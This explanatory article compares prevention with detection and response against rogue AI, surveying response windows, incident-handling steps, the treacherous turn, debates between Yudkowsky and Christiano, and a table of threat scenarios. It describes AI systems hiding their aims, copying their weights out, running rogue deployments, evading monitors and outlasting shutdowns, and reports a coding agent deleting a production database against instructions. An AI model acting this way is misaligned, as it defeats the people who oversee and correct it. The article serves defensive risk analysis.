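# Prevention versus detection and response against rogue AI systems

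## What prevention, detection and response mean for rogue AI

A rogue AI system pursues ends its developer and operator did not intend and acts outside their control. Prevention means stopping a dangerous system from being created or from escaping its developer's control. Defenders can also prepare for prevention to fail, so that they can notice a rogue system (detection), then stop it and undo its effects (response). Most work so far has gone into prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found that the literature deals almost exclusively with prevention and with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

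Whether that neglect is a mistake depends on how long a dangerous system needs to entrench itself after escaping from a company's computers. If it needs a month, a response that begins the next day can still matter, but if it needs an hour, only work that defenders finished before the escape counts.

### Agents, weights and copies

The systems at issue are AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, defines an agent as an AI system that carries out complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight. Where a chatbot would just answer a question, an agent may open a web browser, write and run a program, or hand part of the work to other agents. People worry about escape because agents already have the means to act on computers.

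An agent is built around a model, usually a neural network, which is a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without the training data or the staff that produced it.

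Running a model takes far less computing than training it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, because the developer puts billions or trillions of examples through the network. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, processes only the request at hand and does not change the weights. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word-piece of training text, and inference at about two per weight for each word-piece the model reads or writes. On that rule, training a model on ten trillion word-pieces takes as much computing as running it on thirty trillion. A rogue system can therefore run on far fewer chips than were used to train it, though a leading model is still too large for an ordinary laptop. "Reasoning"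 models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use extra computing each time they run.

A weights file can be copied like any other file, and the copy works as well as the original. Bengio and colleagues point out that when developers release open-weight models for anyone to download, a hosting site can later take the file down, but people who already have it can keep it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Developers also cannot recall a copy that a thief, or the model itself, has moved to another machine, and deleting the original does not affect that copy. Defenders can still hunt for the copies, or deny them the computers, accounts, money, networks and power they need to run. A weights file does no harm unless it is running, so much of the dispute over response is about whether defenders can prevent irreversible damage after a copy is beyond recall.

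### Two aims with one name

People use "prevention" to mean either stopping anyone from building a dangerous system or making sure that a developer who builds one never loses control of it. They often switch between the two meanings in the same argument.

Preventing the construction of a rogue AI requires different work from keeping control of a finished system. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. To prevent construction, developers address capability and propensity, either by not training models past some level of ability or by finding training methods that reliably produce harmless behaviour. To keep control of a finished system, they work mostly on its environment. They run the model in a sandbox (an isolated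 part of a computer system), limit its permissions, guard the weights against theft and watch what the agents do.

The two aims also fail differently. A rule against building a dangerous model fails when one capable developer ignores it, whereas control fails if one developer's safeguards fail even once, at any time the model exists. A developer that releases a dangerous model's weights gives up control from the start, because it can no longer monitor who runs the model or for what.

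Older network security did not need this distinction. NSTAC, a US advisory committee on telecommunications security, used a 1997 model in which prevention meant measures to "preclude or deter an intrusion". In that model, the intruder comes from outside and exists regardless of what the defender does. An AI developer builds the system it has to guard against, so it can also choose not to build it.

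Some cases fall near the border between prevention and response. A monitor that catches an agent copying its weights and halts it both detects and responds, but this counts as prevention as long as the developer never loses control. A system can also go rogue while still on its developer's own computers. If agents run there without human knowledge or permission, which researchers call a rogue deployment, the developer has already lost control.

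### The incident sequence

When prevention fails, computer-security teams have a standard sequence of steps, which are detection, verification, containment, eradication and recovery. Gruetzemacher applies the same sequence to AI. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current US guidance on ordinary incidents, describes what each step involves.

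Detection starts with monitoring. Software gathers records of logins, network traffic and running programs, filters them and passes on whatever looks odd. Many oddities are harmless, so staff then verify that an incident has occurred and estimate how severe it is. Judging how far the incident has spread is often among the hardest parts of the job, according to Nelson and colleagues, and a superficial search can leave an intruder at work indefinitely on machines nobody examined. With a rogue AI system, staff must also establish that an AI is behind the activity, and which one. An agent that rents servers on a stolen credit card looks much like a human criminal doing the same.

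Containment keeps the incident from expanding, for instance by isolating a machine from the network, and can begin before the team has found everything. Eradication then removes what the intruder left behind, such as malicious programs and hijacked accounts, and closes the flaws that let it in. For a rogue AI system, eradication means removing every working copy. Recovery restores normal service, usually from clean backups, though against a very skilled intruder an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every affected machine. Response and recovery together usually took a day or two when incidents were rarer and narrower in scope, but Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

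The riskiest moment in the sequence comes when defenders want to lift containment. If they do so before eradication is complete, Gruetzemacher argues, they are back where they were before containment began. In one hypothetical case, a rogue system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on consumers' devices, together with a small program that follows the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are reconnecting networks, the program reassembles the system, which can now draw on the experience of a failed attempt. Such a plan would take long preparation and login details for a great many devices. But defenders can also fail more simply, by missing one copy on one server. Either way, a shutdown that works on the first day may have to stay in place for a long time.

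Ordinary incident response assumes that the victim will survive to learn from the incident. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to treat another incident as inevitable and to use the lessons of each one to prepare for the next. A company that loses customer records usually survives, but it is disputed whether the victims of a sufficiently capable rogue AI system would.

### The response window

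A response can work only if it finishes in time. The response window is the time between the start of rogue activity and the point after which no available response would work. A response therefore has a chance only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < response window

Timing starts when the rogue activity starts, even if no one has noticed it. Time to detect includes verification. Time to decide is how long people with authority take to choose a course of action, and time to act ends when containment holds. Eradication and recovery can take much longer, as long as containment lasts. Responders can meet the condition and still fail, for example by promptly shutting down the wrong machines.

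An earlier version of the inequality appears in what the security writer Winn Schwartau calls Time Based Security. It treats a system as secure if P > D + R, where P is how long a protective device holds off an attacker, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. A jeweller's plate-glass window has a P of zero. If the alarm trips within a second and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive, the shop is exposed for 121 seconds. In a computer network, detection might take 10 seconds, but telling the staff, getting them to a keyboard and fixing the problem might take another nine minutes. Nobody can measure how long a network's defences will hold, so Schwartau sets P at zero there too and asks how much damage an intruder could do in 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

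That question suits burglary, where losses grow by the minute and an insurer can price them. The fear about rogue AI is of a threshold past which more effort no longer helps, so pessimism can lead to a different strategy. Schwartau distrusts preventive barriers and concludes that organisations should look to detection and reaction first. Someone who thinks the response window for rogue AI is at or near zero reaches the opposite conclusion, because no detection is fast enough and only prevention is left.

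The rogue-AI version also has a separate term for the decision to act. Stopping a burglar harms nobody else, but shutting down a cloud region may cut off thousands of businesses, so the people who spot the problem often lack the authority to act. Nelson and colleagues note that in ordinary companies, the leadership may hold the power to shut down critical services. Less is settled for AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

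An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. At 09:00 on Monday, an agent copies its weights to rented servers. Staff notice the traffic and confirm what it is at 11:00 on Tuesday, 26 hours later. Company leaders and cloud providers take 6 hours to agree on a shutdown, and closing the accounts and isolating the machines takes another 10. The agent is contained at 03:00 on Wednesday, 42 hours after the start.

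If the agent needs 72 hours to spread its copies beyond the reach of any available shutdown, the defenders contain it with 30 hours to spare. If it needs 40, they are two hours too late, even though they detected it and decided what to do well before the deadline. Agreeing in advance who may order the shutdown could cut the decision from 6 hours to 1, and they would then contain the agent at hour 37, in time. But if the agent needs only 20 hours, it is out of reach by 05:00 on Tuesday, six hours before anyone knows there is a problem. A faster decision cannot help then. Quicker detection might, if the other steps also take less time, and so might measures that slow the agent's spread, such as making computers harder to break into beforehand.

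Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable system has just become independent but still relies on computers and networks that defenders can identify. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

Each kind of evidence about rogue AI is relevant to at least one of these four times. Mathematical models of spread, past computer worms and tests of whether AI systems can copy and sustain themselves help estimate the response window. The incidents of 2026, including the July incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, are relevant mainly to the time to detect. Crisis exercises, emergency plans and legal powers are relevant to the time to decide, and engineering studies of how to cut off computers, networks and power are relevant to the time to act.

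### Loss of control

How long the window lasts depends on what counts as beyond recovery. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible".

It is too late to respond once recovery is impossible, but where recovery is only extremely costly, some response would still work. That response might mean cutting networks or power that hospitals and food supplies depend on. Gruetzemacher concludes that the recoverable cases need response plans, while the others need work beforehand to make as many of them as possible recoverable. An example of such work is installing a physical switch, under human control, that can shut down a power station and that no software can override.

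Other wordings set a different threshold. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both use the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The choice of wording can change which cases count. A nationwide network shutdown could be a clear path and still be extremely costly, and responders who see no path at first may find one hours later. The Singapore text also covers people who passively cede control to AI systems, whereas Bengio and colleagues concentrate on systems that actively undermine it. The response window fits the active case better, since a gradual slide into dependence has no definite start from which to measure the window.

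A definition of loss of control that requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible excludes incidents that were easily contained. If an agent copies itself to a rented server and the provider closes the account within the hour, a rogue system was at large, but no loss of control occurred under this definition. Anyone who judged the prospects of response only from events that met the definition would see only the hard cases.

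Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others see a real chance of human extinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the plausibility as weak but sufficient to justify continued monitoring. That judgement affects how much to spend on the problem overall, but how to divide the money between prevention and response depends far more on how fast a rogue system could move.

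Officials will also be slower to order a shutdown that they know will hurt people, because they will want more certainty first, and the delay takes up time in which the shutdown could still work. Gruetzemacher counts secure food supplies and backup power among the defences against rogue AI because leaders will be readier to order a shutdown if they expect their country to get through it.

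## The argument that a capable rogue AI cannot be contained

Some researchers think the response window for a capable rogue AI system is effectively zero, so that defenders would lose however well they had prepared. Their case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable system foresees how people would respond to it.
2. It hides its aims until resistance is too late.
3. It copies itself more widely than defenders can search.
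4. It out-thinks the people who would stop it, or recruits them.
5. Defenders therefore get no second attempt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are among the most forceful defenders of this argument. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "We'd Lose". In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call even trying to contain a superintelligent AI (one far smarter than people) "a dicey affair".

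Whether the argument holds depends largely on whether "capable" means far beyond human ability at everything. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and leading critic of the argument, disputes much of it. But he accepts that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future. The dispute is over whether the first rogue systems will be that powerful, or whether weaker ones will come first and give defenders some practice.

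### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how a system could pass every test and still be dangerous. In Bostrom's story, people have concluded from years of experience that smarter machines are safer, because self-driving cars crash less as their software improves. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, where it behaves better the smarter it gets. They let it out, with fatal results. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and starts to remake the world to suit its own values.

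A weak system with bad aims has a reason to act like a well-meaning one, because its operators would shut it down or retrain it if they saw those aims. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of its aims. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky adds that such a system could hide how intelligent it is.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expects the engineers to build a successor with similar goals. It could then malfunction in a way that teaches them a false lesson, so that they trust the next system more. In another of his cases, the AI is not deceptive at first. Its goal is to please its sponsor, and it gives helpful answers and makes money because that is the best way it has to do so. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable,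 a plan no earlier test could have found because the AI did not have it yet.

The timing of the turn depends on what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gave the definition as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Nobody can stop an AI that has such an advantage, and an AI that lacks it can keep quiet until it gains it. If it waits this long, defenders will have nothing to notice until it is too late to respond.

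### Whether a system could hide for long enough

A system that waits for the right moment has to conceal its aims, and perhaps its abilities, through months of training and use. Christiano doubts that it could hide its abilities, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which would weed out a system that held back. He also argues that before anyone has an AI that could overpower humanity, they will have AIs that can do something slightly less impressive. This reply does not address hidden aims, because a system can do its best at every task and still conceal what it would do if it were free.

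The two men also disagree about how much developers can learn in advance about deception. Yudkowsky argues that many problems of superintelligent systems will not appear in weaker ones. If deception appears at about the average level of ability for such problems, around half of them will appear only after systems have begun to deceive. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they solve it, he argues, they can go on to study the later problems, which hardly matter otherwise because everyone will die anyway.

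The first systems that try to deceive people may also be bad at it, which, as one commenter on Christiano's essay points out, would give developers some chances to learn. Bostrom's AI also has to judge correctly when it has become unstoppable, which is hard for a system that has never tried. If it acts too early, defenders may catch it, but if it waits to be certain, its developer may replace it with a newer model first. Gruetzemacher expects that credible emergency plans and hardened infrastructure would deter some systems by making success harder to predict. These measures might also just lead a patient system to wait longer.

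### How large an advantage is decisive

Members of Grace's reading group argued about how a small group could dominate the world. One gave the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others objected that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo thought the rebels strengthened the comparison, because an AI would find human allies too. It might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge afterwards.

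Christiano, who also took part, argued from economics. If a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Leading developers now spend many times that budget, so they would need a proportionally smaller rise. He also thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to plunder everyone else and get away with it. He therefore thought a decisive advantage would require a rapid jump in ability that took the world by surprise.

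Christiano allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world. But he would have been "quite surprised" if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. By 2022, he wrote that COVID had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to such a challenge. Gruetzemacher's 2026 finding that response is neglected suggests Christiano was right to lower it.

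### Copies and the machines they need

The Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book reports their claim that a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere and leave people unable to switch it off. The reviewer writes that a machine that still had to trick or bribe people would be showing its weakness, because they could still switch it off. In the argument, copying is supposed to remove that option.

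Whether a rogue AI can be contained depends on what its copies can do. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs in order to function worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. Some of these may be enough for it to survive in one region. A stored copy does nothing until it runs, so defenders could miss some copies and still contain the system. To escape containment, the system must keep enough copies running on machines that have suitable chips and that defenders cannot find or will not switch off.

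Defenders may be unwilling to shut down the machines a rogue AI runs on because they depend on them too. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay about what makes an AI system hard to turn off, questions who "we" are when people say that we can just unplug it, and how we would agree to do so. If the rogue copies share data centres with hospitals and payment systems, reaching agreement could take days.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has treated the ability to survive outside human control as a threshold that future systems might cross. MIRI cites Anthropic's description of a safety level, ASL-4, which the company associated with AI that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this level could arrive between 2025 and 2028. With this approach, testers can assess whether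 each new model could escape a search, without having to settle the question for AI in general.

### Speed, persuasion and allies

Speed is one reason to expect a system to out-think its opponents. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a powerful AI that could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, a response that takes 42 hours gives each copy the equivalent of 175 days to think. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software the AI has to use, may slow it down. A delivery takes as long for an AI as for anyone else, so speed helps it more with planning than with tasks where it has to wait for people and machines.

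Yudkowsky's argument relies more on a superintelligence's greater understanding than on its speed. People in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air came out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they did not know. He thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly as thirteenth-century people understood physics, so a superintelligence could defeat them by methods that would make no sense to them even if they saw the plan. Since human operators are not secure against such methods, he expects confinement to work only on relatively weak systems.

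But he also grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at a game as simple as noughts and crosses. Intelligence likewise helps less against a power cut than in a conversation, which is one reason some researchers look to physical and mathematical limits as defences. However, someone still has to decide to cut the power, and a persuasive system could try to talk that person out of it.

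Christiano questions whether superhuman persuasion would arrive so early. He thinks superhuman research ability is more likely to come first, though either could, because developers train AI systems mainly for research and development, give them tools for it and have many of them work on it together. Defenders might then have the help of very capable research systems before they faced a highly manipulative AI. More generally, he expects that by the time any AI could decisively overpower humanity, other AI systems will either have killed people in more mundane ways or have transformed human technology.

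Yudkowsky doubts that such helpers would stay on the human side, because sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about each other's code and strike bargains that exclude humans. Christiano answers that early systems will be too messy for this and will have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do. Developers could also train them to compete, for instance by rewarding one AI for finding compelling objections to another's proposals.

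Defenders may not have these helpers for long. According to the later *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, progress could be gradual and predictable up to systems that do research unaided, then jump to superintelligence. Plans to use AI for defence depend on stopping at a system that can do research unaided but is not yet much more competent than people, and stopping there is difficult.

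### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot make dangerous AI safe by trial and error, the way they usually solve hard problems. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a level of intelligence at which failure kills everyone, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. He does not claim that the problem is impossible in principle, and he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

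Yudkowsky is writing about alignment, but the point also applies to response, because defenders cannot safely rehearse a shutdown against a system strong enough to defeat the attempt. Yudkowsky also expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. Defenders who stopped the first such system would then soon face more, unless governments had agreed in the meantime to halt development.

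Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and learn from experiments on them. He worries that developers may not bother, because they can build valuable products without solving the problem.

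A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that gradual progress cannot remove the danger of a single fatal try, though some people hope it will. However gradual the progress, the commenter says, people must at some point move from failures they can observe and learn from to a situation where "failure kills the observer".

The commenter is right that a gap remains between the last failure people survive and the first they would not, but the size of that gap matters. If systems improve in small steps, the two failures will closely resemble each other, and a response that worked on the first has a fair chance of working on the second. After a large jump in capability, it may not. Concealment makes past failures a less reliable guide even when the steps are small, because defenders learn only from systems that hid badly enough to be caught.

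In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also write that superintelligences "don't give warning shots". They argue that a disaster people could survive and learn from would almost certainly involve a much weaker AI that makes clumsy mistakes. By that reasoning, the incidents of 2026 can show only how defenders fare against weak systems, and even a perfect record would be little evidence of how they would fare against strong ones. Anyone who shares Christiano's expectations would learn more from the same incidents, since on that view defenders would meet weak systems first.

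Critics complain that this makes the argument hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory and parables where readers would expect evidence, and devote one of the book's three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. A review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, points out that their case does not depend on that story. They claim only that the smartest entity around would have many ways to win that no human had thought of. Refuting one scenario therefore does not refute the claim, and defenders cannot test it by blocking the routes they can think of.

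### The computability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use a separate, mathematical argument to reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a control program that must block a superintelligent machine whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. The control program needs a function, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly decides whether any program R, given any input D, will harm humans.

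They show that no such function exists by connecting it to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) exists.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
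4. HaltHarm harms people if T stops. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and harms nobody. So

   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can include any input for those programs. Judging the machine would then require judging every program, which is impossible.

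The proof is sound, but it only rules out a procedure that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that a particular operating system works as specified.

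CSER also rejects the assumption about superintelligence, because developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This objection applies less clearly to today's agents, which routinely write and run their own programs. But a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, and CSER notes that we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. CSER accepts that predicting a complex AI can still be very difficult in practice.

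Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this. Approximate methods remain possible, and at best their error rate could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. They write that computability theory cannot answer whether that practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, although it concludes on other grounds that powerful AI is uncontainable. It cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a perfectly leakproof box "impossible, or at least pointless".

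The theorem has even less bearing on response, because responders can cut the power to a computer without knowing what its program would have done next. The theorem rules out a filter that stops every harmful program and passes every harmless one. Refusing to run any program would still contain them all, though it would also make them useless. If anything, the theorem is a reason to prepare a response, since it means that no general test before release can be infallible.

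### Which premises evidence could settle

Testers can check whether a system foresees the response by testing how well it predicts what its operators will do and whether it behaves differently when it appears to believe they are watching. It is harder to establish whether a system is hiding its aims, because if a search for hidden aims finds nothing, either there are none or the system hid them well. Researchers can partly get around this problem by deliberately training a hidden aim into a model and counting how often other people find it.

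The premise about copying is the easiest to check. Testers can determine whether a model can copy and sustain itself and how much computing power each working copy needs. Cloud providers can measure how quickly they find and close the accounts the copies use.

Evidence can settle only part of the claim that a system would outthink or recruit its opponents. Tests can show whether AI systems become good at research before they become persuasive, and how often people or other AI systems resist recruitment. But tests on weaker systems cannot establish whether a system far smarter than its testers would find a way to win that they had missed. The conclusion that defenders get no second attempt also depends on a forecast of how far the first system able to defeat them will be ahead of the last one they stopped. Measuring how fast AI systems improve can narrow that forecast, but a sudden jump could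 still prove it wrong.

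## Which threat scenarios leave time to respond

People use "rogue AI" both for a coding agent that deletes the wrong files and for a superintelligence that outwits every government. A response that stops the first would hardly slow the second. The table lists eight scenarios that account for most of the debate, ordered from the longest response window to the shortest. The last column gives rough estimates based on how each scenario works, because nobody has measured the windows. A more capable system would shorten most of these windows.

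| Scenario | What starts the clock | What could reveal it | What ends the window | Likely window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of control through dependence | No single event; institutions hand over more work each year | Staff who can no longer do the work themselves; shutdowns nobody dares to order | Society cannot function without the systems | Years |
| A misbehaving system on known hardware | The first unauthorised act | Logs, monitors, damaged files | The system copies itself elsewhere or disables its operators' controls | Months, though one act can do damage in seconds |
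| An open-weight model set loose by people | Someone launches it with harmful instructions or no supervision | Reports from victims and hosting companies | Copies run on more machines than defenders can find or close | Days to months; nil for recalling the weights |
| A population replicating on rented or hacked machines | The first working copy outside the developer's control | Stolen payment cards, odd traffic, missing computing time | New copies start faster than defenders remove old ones, and no available shutdown reaches them all | Days to months |
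| A rogue deployment inside a developer | Agents start running without permission | Chips in use with no job on record | The agents control the monitoring, or copy the weights out | Days |
| A single irreversible strike, such as a released pathogen | Preparations begin | Suspicious orders for materials or laboratory work | Release | Days or weeks before release; nil afterwards |
| A system that hides until it holds a decisive advantage | Concealment begins | A search for hidden aims, or a slip by the system | The system gains the advantage | Months on the calendar; nil once it acts openly |
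| A sudden jump in capability | The stronger system starts running | Test scores, a leap in the pace of research | The system can defeat any response | Minutes or nil |

One system can pass through several of these scenarios. An agent might misbehave on its developer's computers, start an unauthorised deployment there, then copy its weights to rented servers and multiply. Defenders who miss it at one stage may catch it at the next, but they will control fewer of the machines it runs on.

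### Systems on known computers

Operators have the best chance of stopping a misbehaving system when it runs on hardware they own, because they know which machines to switch off and need nobody's permission. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation that governs every agent in a system can by itself act on the whole system. It loses that power when several organisations' agents share an environment under agreed rules, and no central authority governs agents on the open internet. Deciding what to do therefore tends to take longer as agents spread across organisations, even if the technical fix stays the same.

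Damage can occur even when operators have ample time to regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) mentions a coding agent that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Its operators regained control easily, but only after the deletion. Only tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion, since a response could stop only the agent's later actions.

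Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* divides catastrophes into those that involve a rogue deployment and those that do not. An agent that sabotages its assigned work still runs where its operators expect it, under their monitoring. A rogue deployment is harder to notice, even on the same machines, because its agents run outside that monitoring and staff have to spot activity that belongs to no job they know of.

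METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The four developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust against the developers' security and monitoring.

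A developer has some time to find and stop a fragile rogue deployment, but METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a METR estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows almost fivefold in nine months, so a finding from March 2026 is weak evidence about agents in December. METR also let companies leave the exercise silently before they approved the release of any private information, so a developer with worse results could be missing from the report.

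### Copies on other people's computers

METR's earlier work dealt with agents in the outside world. In July 2023, when it was also known as ARC Evals, METR proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation, which concerned an agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new difficulties. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that METR did not require the agent to steal its own weights.

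The response depends heavily on whether the agent has copied the model's weights. An agent can be a small program that sends each request over the internet to a model on the developer's computers. Such a program is easy to copy, but every copy stops working if the developer closes the accounts it uses. Those accounts are hard to tell from millions of legitimate ones. If the agent copies the weights as well, closing the accounts does not stop it, and a copy can keep running on a local network with no outside connection. The agent then needs powerful computers of its own, which is a new weakness.

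Anthropic adopted a variant of METR's idea, with more emphasis on whether a model could exploit software flaws, deceive people and survive if nobody intervened. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. METR published a longer analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024, but later gave the scenario lower priority. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, puts rogue deployments inside AI developers first.

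There is a good case for that order, because rogue agents inside a developer would have immediate access to the newest models and a great many chips, whereas copies outside must first find money and computers. But the outside threat remains. AI agents have since tried to copy themselves out in controlled evaluations, and later tests have measured how well they can do it.

Rogue AI copies that buy or steal computing power leave traces, and their population takes time to grow. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. Defenders struggle to remove them all because the agents keep copying themselves and changing how they evade detection. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* makes the same point, that there is no "single off switch" once copies spread. Defenders would have to find the copies host by host, or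 shut down infrastructure that others also use.

A swarm of weak agents might never reach the point of no return. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), ordinary cyberattacks cost trillions of dollars a year worldwide but are still largely manageable, in large part because defenders look for flaws and patch them at least as soon as attackers find them. The swarm could become a similar permanent nuisance. The response window would start to matter if the agents found a way to improve themselves or switched to a stronger model that someone had released or stolen.

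People may also start such a population on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats this as a separate threat model, which it calls AI worms, and warns that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to launch them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and tell it to spread, so the model needs no hidden aims. An agent that replicates on its own initiative faces additional barriers.

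When someone deliberately releases a rogue AI, no developer is watching the model, so detection depends on victims, hosting companies and security firms. Even if defenders delete every running copy, the person who launched it can do so again while free and in possession of the model file, so part of the response falls to the police.

### Hidden systems, sudden jumps and single strikes

A system that hides until it holds a decisive advantage can leave defenders a long window to respond that they don't use because they haven't noticed the threat. Suppose it begins to conceal its plans on 1 March and becomes unstoppable on 1 September. The window is six months if measured from the start of the concealment, but defenders have no time to respond if they notice nothing until the system acts openly in September. People who disagree about whether the window is "months" or "nil" may agree about every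 event and differ only on when to start counting.

A faster shutdown helps in this scenario only if detection comes earlier or the system acts too early. Gruetzemacher suggests that the system may take significant risks if it knows its developer will soon replace it and preparation has removed the easiest routes to power.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario about such a system. Researchers at a fictional company find evidence that its newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them while it still runs on the company's computers. In one of the story's two endings, the people in charge keep using Agent-4 because they fear losing a race with China. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to it, and in 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, they shut Agent-4 down and build systems that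 are easier to monitor.

In both endings of *AI 2027*, detection comes early enough for the developer to respond, so the outcome depends on whether it does, and it has strong reasons not to. Critics and supporters often overlook this part of the plot when they cite the scenario as a story about an unstoppable superintelligence.

The response can also come too late when people do decide to act. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is a player's account of an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The AI obviously went rogue, and the players agreed to unplug the servers worldwide. They needed a few months to do this, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most players thought it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone else. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have competed with it.

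The result depended on assuming that a superintelligence could rebuild from a few hidden computers, which a game cannot test. A more practical warning is that the shutdown took months to organise. A threat that could spread within days would escape such a response even if it were far less intelligent.

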